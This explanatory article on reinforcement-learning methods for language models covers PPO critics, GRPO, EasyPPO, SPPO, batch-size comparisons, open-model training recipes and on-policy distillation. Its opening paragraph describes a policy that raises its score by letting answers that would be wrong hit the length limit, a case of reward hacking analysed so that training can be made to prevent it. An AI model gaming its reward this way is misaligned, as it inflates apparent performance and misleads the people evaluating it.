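For example, a policy may finish half its answers and get 80 per cent of those right, while truncated answers earn nothing. The filtered critic predicts 0.8, so finished answers have an average advantage of zero. The policy could then score 100 per cent on finished answers by letting every attempt that would have been wrong run into the limit, without solving any more problems. A critic trained on all answers predicts 0.4, which gives finished answers an average advantage of +0.4 and makes finishing more likely.

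Zhou and colleagues saw this happen in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 200 open-ended programming problems. When they excluded truncated answers from the training of both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished answers rose, but nearly all answers eventually exceeded the 32,768-token limit. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's data worked best, but truncation still surged near step 160.

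They attribute the remaining instability to prompts whose rewards vary widely. For the critic's output layer, with input features $h$, the average squared gradient from one answer to a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = \|h\|^2\Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)\Big]$$

As the critic improves, the first term shrinks but the second remains. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.03 on another, even a perfect critic gets gradients ten times as large from the first prompt. These gradients cancel out over many answers but not within one batch, so the prompts with the noisiest rewards dominate each update.

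EasyPPO therefore divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which is given a minimum value to prevent extreme weights. It also splits each batch into four for the critic's updates. Training code scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, so one extreme answer now weakens the signal from only a quarter of the batch.

The next table shows each method's best validation score on a scale of 0 to 100. FrontierCS contains programming problems with graded scores, and Search-R1 contains questions that the model answers using a search engine.

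| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy's data | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| PPO with a critic that predicts a distribution | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO's gains over PPO are 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points. Each result comes from one run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The evidence on stability is stronger. Every method except EasyPPO collapsed on at least one task. Zhou and colleagues also repeated EasyPPO and PPO with only the policy's data filtered three times each on FrontierCS. EasyPPO never collapsed, while the other method collapsed twice.

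These results don't show how critics compare with group averages, because every method tested has a critic. EasyPPO makes PPO more stable, but training still has to wait for a group of 16 or 32 answers per prompt, which EasyPPO needs to estimate how much the rewards vary.

### One prediction per prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, draw a different conclusion from the critic's troubles. They plotted a PPO critic's predictions for a number of mathematics problems and found that it could tell correct from incorrect answers only near the end. Sequence-level PPO (SPPO), which they published in April 2026, therefore asks the critic for a single number, the chance that the policy will solve the prompt $x$. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage:

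$$\hat{A} = R - V(x)$$

SPPO replaces GRPO's group average with a network that needs only one answer per prompt. Averaged over five mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 per cent with SPPO, 47.1 with GRPO and 44.1 with PPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.1, 57.4 and 56.4 respectively.

Judging how hard a problem is should be easier than solving it, so the critic may not need to be as large as the policy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 58.6 per cent, half a point more than with the larger critic, and peak memory use fell by 12.8 per cent. The small critic therefore did at least as well in this test, though the difference in scores is too small to show that it was better.

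Wang and colleagues report that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. A large speedup is plausible, since GRPO generated eight answers to each prompt. But the ratio depends heavily on where each method's scores level off. The final scores differ by less than a point, so a slightly lower target could have given a very different ratio. The comparison also measured hardware time on one system, and asynchronous generation would change how much time the extra answers add.

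SPPO's critic estimated the policy's success rates only roughly, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and measured rates across 200 prompts. For problems that the policy almost never solved, it predicted about 0.5. Each failed answer to such a problem then has an advantage of about −0.5, while GRPO would make no update from a group of eight failures. Because the error is in a baseline, it does not bias the policy updates, but it adds noise to them on problems where successes are rare.

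Predictions at every token may still be useful despite PPO's poor results in these tests. Wang and colleagues ran PPO at $\lambda = 1$ with batches of 256 or 512 prompts, and it collapsed with the smaller model. Hu and colleagues had trained stably at the same $\lambda$ with 8,192 answers per update. Hou and colleagues also found that predictions at every token worked better than one per turn for models that use tools. A plausible explanation for the different results is that a solution written without interruption gives a critic few clear signs of progress before the end, whereas the result of a command can abruptly change the chance of success.

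### Agreement on the critic's target, disagreement on lambda

All of these methods ultimately train the critic on the final reward instead of on targets computed from its own predictions, which caused PPO's earlier collapse. They differ in how much the policy's advantages depend on the critic's predictions at later tokens. The last column shows how much weight the final reward still has at the first token of an answer.

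| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Policy's $\lambda$ for an answer of length $L$ | Weight of the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPCO | 1 | $1 - 1/(0.4L)$ | 0.08 |
| SAO | 1 | $1 - 1/(1.5L)$ | 0.51 |
| Li2SAO | 8, then 1 | Group average, then $1 - 1/(1.5L)$ | 0.51 after the switch |
| EasyPPO | 16 or 32 | 1 | 1 |
| SPPO | 1 | Not needed | 1 |

Batch size does not explain the differences in $\lambda$. Larger batches favour a higher $\lambda$, but SAO uses a higher value than BPCO even though its batches contain an eighth as many rollouts. The papers give little direct evidence for their choices. Qi and colleagues compared their adaptive setting only with fixed values of 0.99 and 1, and Hou and colleagues do not report trying other values.

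The comparison by Qi and colleagues suggests that a more accurate critic makes a lower $\lambda$ usable, so a value that suits one critic may be wrong for another. With the original critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ made training unstable. With the repaired critic, it fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 later declined. Setting $\lambda = 1$ was slower but avoided the decline, and the adaptive setting kept much of the speed with less overfitting. LiSAO used SAO's $\lambda$ without the pretraining that had made SAO's critic reliable, which may explain part of its slow start.

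## PPO and GRPO compared, and what laboratories use

DeepSeek supported its choice of GRPO with a small comparison on competition mathematics, reported in an appendix to the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The comparison used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at its usual 0.95, but came close to it with $\lambda = 1$.

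Setting $\lambda$ to 1 does not always work. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a PPO run at $\lambda = 1$ on four olympiad problems, in which the returns began to grow exponentially around step 100. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, so the model apparently never solved a problem. The run is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model can learn.

DeepSeek's appendix gives no batch size for its test, which makes the result hard to generalise. Larger batches reduce GRPO's noise but not the bias of a PPO run that relies heavily on its critic, so which method does better can depend on batch size. Lambert says in *Lecture 4* that clipping ties PPO's effective step size to the batch size, and that changing the learning rate alone cannot compensate. *VAPO* and SAO both reported that critics beat group averages, but *VAPO* used 512 rollouts per update and SAO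 used 128, so neither result shows what happens at 4,096.

### The same comparison at many batch sizes

Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used three settings:

- **Control.** Small networks swung up a pendulum or drove HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a single reward at the end.
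- **Mathematics.** A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10,000 problems for 800 updates.
- **Terminal agents.** A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 200 updates on about 14,000 tasks that it had to complete by typing commands.

PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, which weights each token by its probability ratio and drops tokens whose ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. Neither method used PPO's clipping, so the experiments compare a critic with group averages, not the two complete algorithms. The critic learned from final rewards and was pretrained in the language model runs. PPO sampled one rollout per prompt and GRPO up to 16. PPO's $\lambda$ adapted to answer length, with the parameter $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The lowest $\alpha$ relies most on the critic's later predictions.

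The table shows average test scores in per cent. Before training, the models scored 20.0 in mathematics and 18.0 on terminal tasks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
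| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 in mathematics, PPO was 1.4 points ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 16 and 2.0 points behind at 1,024.

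PPO's lead at the smallest batch sizes may come partly from GRPO's small groups. A batch of 4 contained two groups of two answers, and a batch of 16 contained four groups of four, so the group averages were poor baselines.

The number of updates was the same at every batch size, so larger batches also used more data. In mathematics, the smallest runs used 3,200 rollouts and the largest about 3.3 million. That thousandfold increase raised GRPO's score by 7.8 points and the best PPO score by 5.2. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the first few thousand rollouts.

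The control tasks separate the effect of episode length from other differences between tasks. On the pendulum, GRPO began to outperform PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200. On the running robot, GRPO never caught up with PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ or 1.5 when episodes had 200 actions. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of the 18 control comparisons.

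Removing bootstrapping altogether, by setting $\lambda = 1$, changed little in the control tasks. At every batch size, PPO scored within 0.004 of its score with $\alpha = 1.5$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic can therefore be useful even if it serves only as a baseline.

### Why the lead changes hands

Wei and colleagues explain these results by how closely the estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, bias multiplies the expected cosine of the angle between the two by a factor $c$, which gives

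$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine that remains after averaging over unlimited rollouts. It is 1 for an unbiased estimate and lower if the critic's errors change the direction of the average estimate. The noise scale $\nu$ is defined as before, but relative to the average estimate instead of the true gradient. As $B$ grows, the noise term disappears, but the cosine never exceeds $c$.

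Suppose that PPO has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$.

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 |

To find where the lead changes, set the two squared cosines equal and solve for $B$. With the subscripts P for PPO and G for GRPO, this gives

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2} = \frac{0.36 \times 1{,}000 - 0.81 \times 100}{0.81 - 0.36} = 620$$

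If a longer task makes both noise scales ten times as large, the crossover moves to 6,200 rollouts. Relying less on the critic also delays it. With a PPO alignment of 0.85 and a noise scale of 400, the crossover comes near 4,550 rollouts, and even with unlimited rollouts the cosines differ by only 0.05. A difference that small could easily look like a tie in training, as it did for the higher values of $\alpha$ in mathematics.

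DeepSeek's test fits the same explanation. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's errors bias the advantages in a long answer, which lowers $c$. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes that bias and leaves only the difference in noise. This is a guess, since DeepSeek did not measure its gradients.

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes at each saved policy and computed $c$ and $\nu$ from the largest batches. The formula predicted the cosines at six smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 on the running robot and 0.015 on the pendulum. On the robot, PPO always had the lower alignment, and heavy reliance on the critic lowered it further as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not always reduce noise.

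The support is weaker for language models. Their training reuses slightly old samples, averages over answers of different lengths and uses an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient. A better update direction at one step also does not guarantee better results after hundreds of updates, because the two methods soon reach different policies.

### Compute, and how far the results extend

A critic adds compute to each update but can reduce the number of rollouts needed. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512 (33.8 against 32.9 per cent). The PPO run needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. Pretraining the critic adds 50 GPU-hours, which brings PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. These figures exclude the processors that ran the agents' commands, whose use grows with the number of rollouts, so PPO's full saving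 in compute was probably larger.

The advantage shifted to GRPO at large budgets. With 2,048 rollouts per update, it matched both versions of PPO using 18 to 29 per cent less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the best average overall, and larger batches used more compute without improving on it.

Wei and colleagues used language models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each version once for the terminal tasks, so the standard errors reflect repeated tests of one trained model and omit the variation between training runs. This makes the lead of 5.9 points less certain than it looks. For each mathematics result, they did three training runs.

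The critics also received information that the policy did not: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and the target state on terminal tasks. In a separate mathematics experiment, this information raised the critic's explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97 but changed average test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. There was no such experiment for terminal tasks, where a critic without the grading tests might have helped less.

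Most published batch sizes are in the range where critics helped little in these experiments, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage used 512 rollouts per update. For its 2026 models, Nvidia used 8,192 rollouts in general training, 4,096 for a reasoning specialist and 1,024 for an agent specialist. The last figure lies between the batch sizes at which PPO led on terminal tasks and those at which it tied. But Nvidia's agents could work on a task for up to two hours, and its models are much larger than those in the experiments, so the crossover could occur at a very different batch size.

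### What the reports on open models disclose

Most of the 2025 and 2026 reports that describe an optimiser name GRPO or a close variant. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) combines GRPO with masking to handle differences between the sampler and the trainer, and trains on all its tasks at once. CISPO, from MiniMax, and GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen researchers, change how the update weights or clips tokens. Like GRPO, neither uses a critic.

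*GLM-5* (2026) gives an unusually complete training recipe for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The reasoning stage uses GRPO with groups of 32 and *DAPO*'s clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28. It also drops any token whose probabilities under the sampler and trainer differ by more than a factor of two. The team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. For agent tasks, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, and the loss excludes text from the environment.

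A few months later, Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on agent tasks with SAO, which uses a critic. This is the clearest disclosed case of a laboratory returning to a critic, although Hou and colleagues do not say how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to reason on single-turn problems.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps GRPO, with settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, but uses it to train separate specialist models. For tasks without an automatic check, the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, replacing the reward model that DeepSeek previously trained to output a single score. Reinforcement learning also improves the policy's judging.

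*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes another way to make up for the missing critic. When its specialist model for software bugs is trained, every token normally receives the same credit, based on the result of the hidden tests. But if the agent writes a malformed tool call, the training code gives the tokens at fault a negative advantage. Such rules assign credit to individual tokens without a critic, but only for mistakes that a program can recognise.

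In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a similar rule sets the advantage of a video answer to −5 if its reasoning section is malformed. With groups of 16, GRPO's normalised advantages cannot fall below about −3.9, so the rule penalises bad formatting more than GRPO could penalise the lowest-scoring answer in a group.

| Source | Reasoning tasks | Agent tasks | Distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
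| *DeepSeek-R1* | Group average | Little training | None |
| *GLM-5* | Group average | Group average | From the model's own earlier stages |
| Hou and colleagues, on GLM-5.2 | Not stated | Critic | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Group average | Group average | From more than ten specialists |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Group average | Group average | From more than ten specialists, in two rounds |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Group average | Group average | From six specialists, for Super only |

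The reports show which methods worked well enough to use, but a laboratory's choice of method is not a controlled comparison. Developers also pick methods that fit their existing software. GRPO removes the critic, its loss, its initialisation and the GAE calculation, so a team that can run large batches has practical reasons to prefer it even if training with a critic would work equally well.

### On-policy distillation

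The last column of the table refers to on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of a student model's own answers. Lambert credits MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with introducing the version with several teachers, each for prompts in its own area.

In its simplest form, distillation replaces the advantage in a policy gradient update with

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

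where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. A token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. This is the k1 estimate of the KL divergence with its sign reversed, and with the teacher in place of the reference model.

Suppose the student gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The advantage is 0.588 if the student samples A and −1.609 if it samples B. Both updates raise the log-odds of A, by 0.294 and 0.805 respectively, or 0.549 on average. The student learns from every token, whether or not the final answer is correct, without a verifier or a critic.

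Distillation also does not need a group of answers to each prompt. The recipe in *GLM-5* cuts the group size from 32 to 1 for distillation and uses batches of 1,024. Nvidia's researchers also sampled one answer per prompt for Nemotron 3 Ultra, after finding that sampling more did not help.

The reports disagree on whether to score only the sampled token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, doing so makes the gradient noisy and often destabilizes training. DeepSeek therefore compares the student and teacher over the whole vocabulary, which in the example gives a push of 0.549 every time. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities for each token would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed. Nvidia scores only the sampled token and limits the noise by masking extreme ratios.

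Two recipes for this procedure keep PPO's clipped objective but use neither a critic nor the group average that replaced the critic in GRPO. *GLM-5* inserts the new advantage into its GRPO loss, which includes clipping, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also applies PPO-style clipping.

Laboratories adopted distillation mainly because one model has to learn many skills. Nvidia's researchers found that each area supplied only a small part of a mixed batch, which diluted the learning signal for that area. Z.ai trained in successive stages and used distillation to recover skills that later stages had weakened. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation, which it says largely avoids the performance losses that come from mixing tasks or merging the weights of specialist models.

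The combined stage can be short. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, general reinforcement learning took 120 updates of 8,192 rollouts each, or about 983,000 rollouts. Distillation took 30 updates of 512 rollouts and 40 of 1,024, or about 56,000 in total, less than 6 per cent as many. The difference is plausible because a teacher scores every token, whereas a pass-or-fail check scores only the whole answer. But the distillation total excludes the rollouts used to train the teachers, which came to 328,000 for the reasoning specialist alone.

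Distillation has its own problems. In the Nemotron 3.5 work, some test scores peaked within a few updates and then fell, so the researchers first taught the skills that the student learned faster. They then used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for those skills while the student learned the slower ones, much as RLHF uses a reference model. Their update also treats the preceding text as fixed, so it ignores how an early token affects later disagreement with the teacher.

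Some specialists need no reinforcement learning of their own. Nvidia trained its search specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra by supervised imitation alone.

### Closed models

The optimisers used to train current reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are best treated as unknown. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those distilled from several teachers, but he cites no OpenAI document for this. Even if he is right, OpenAI could have trained the teachers with PPO, GRPO or an unpublished method.
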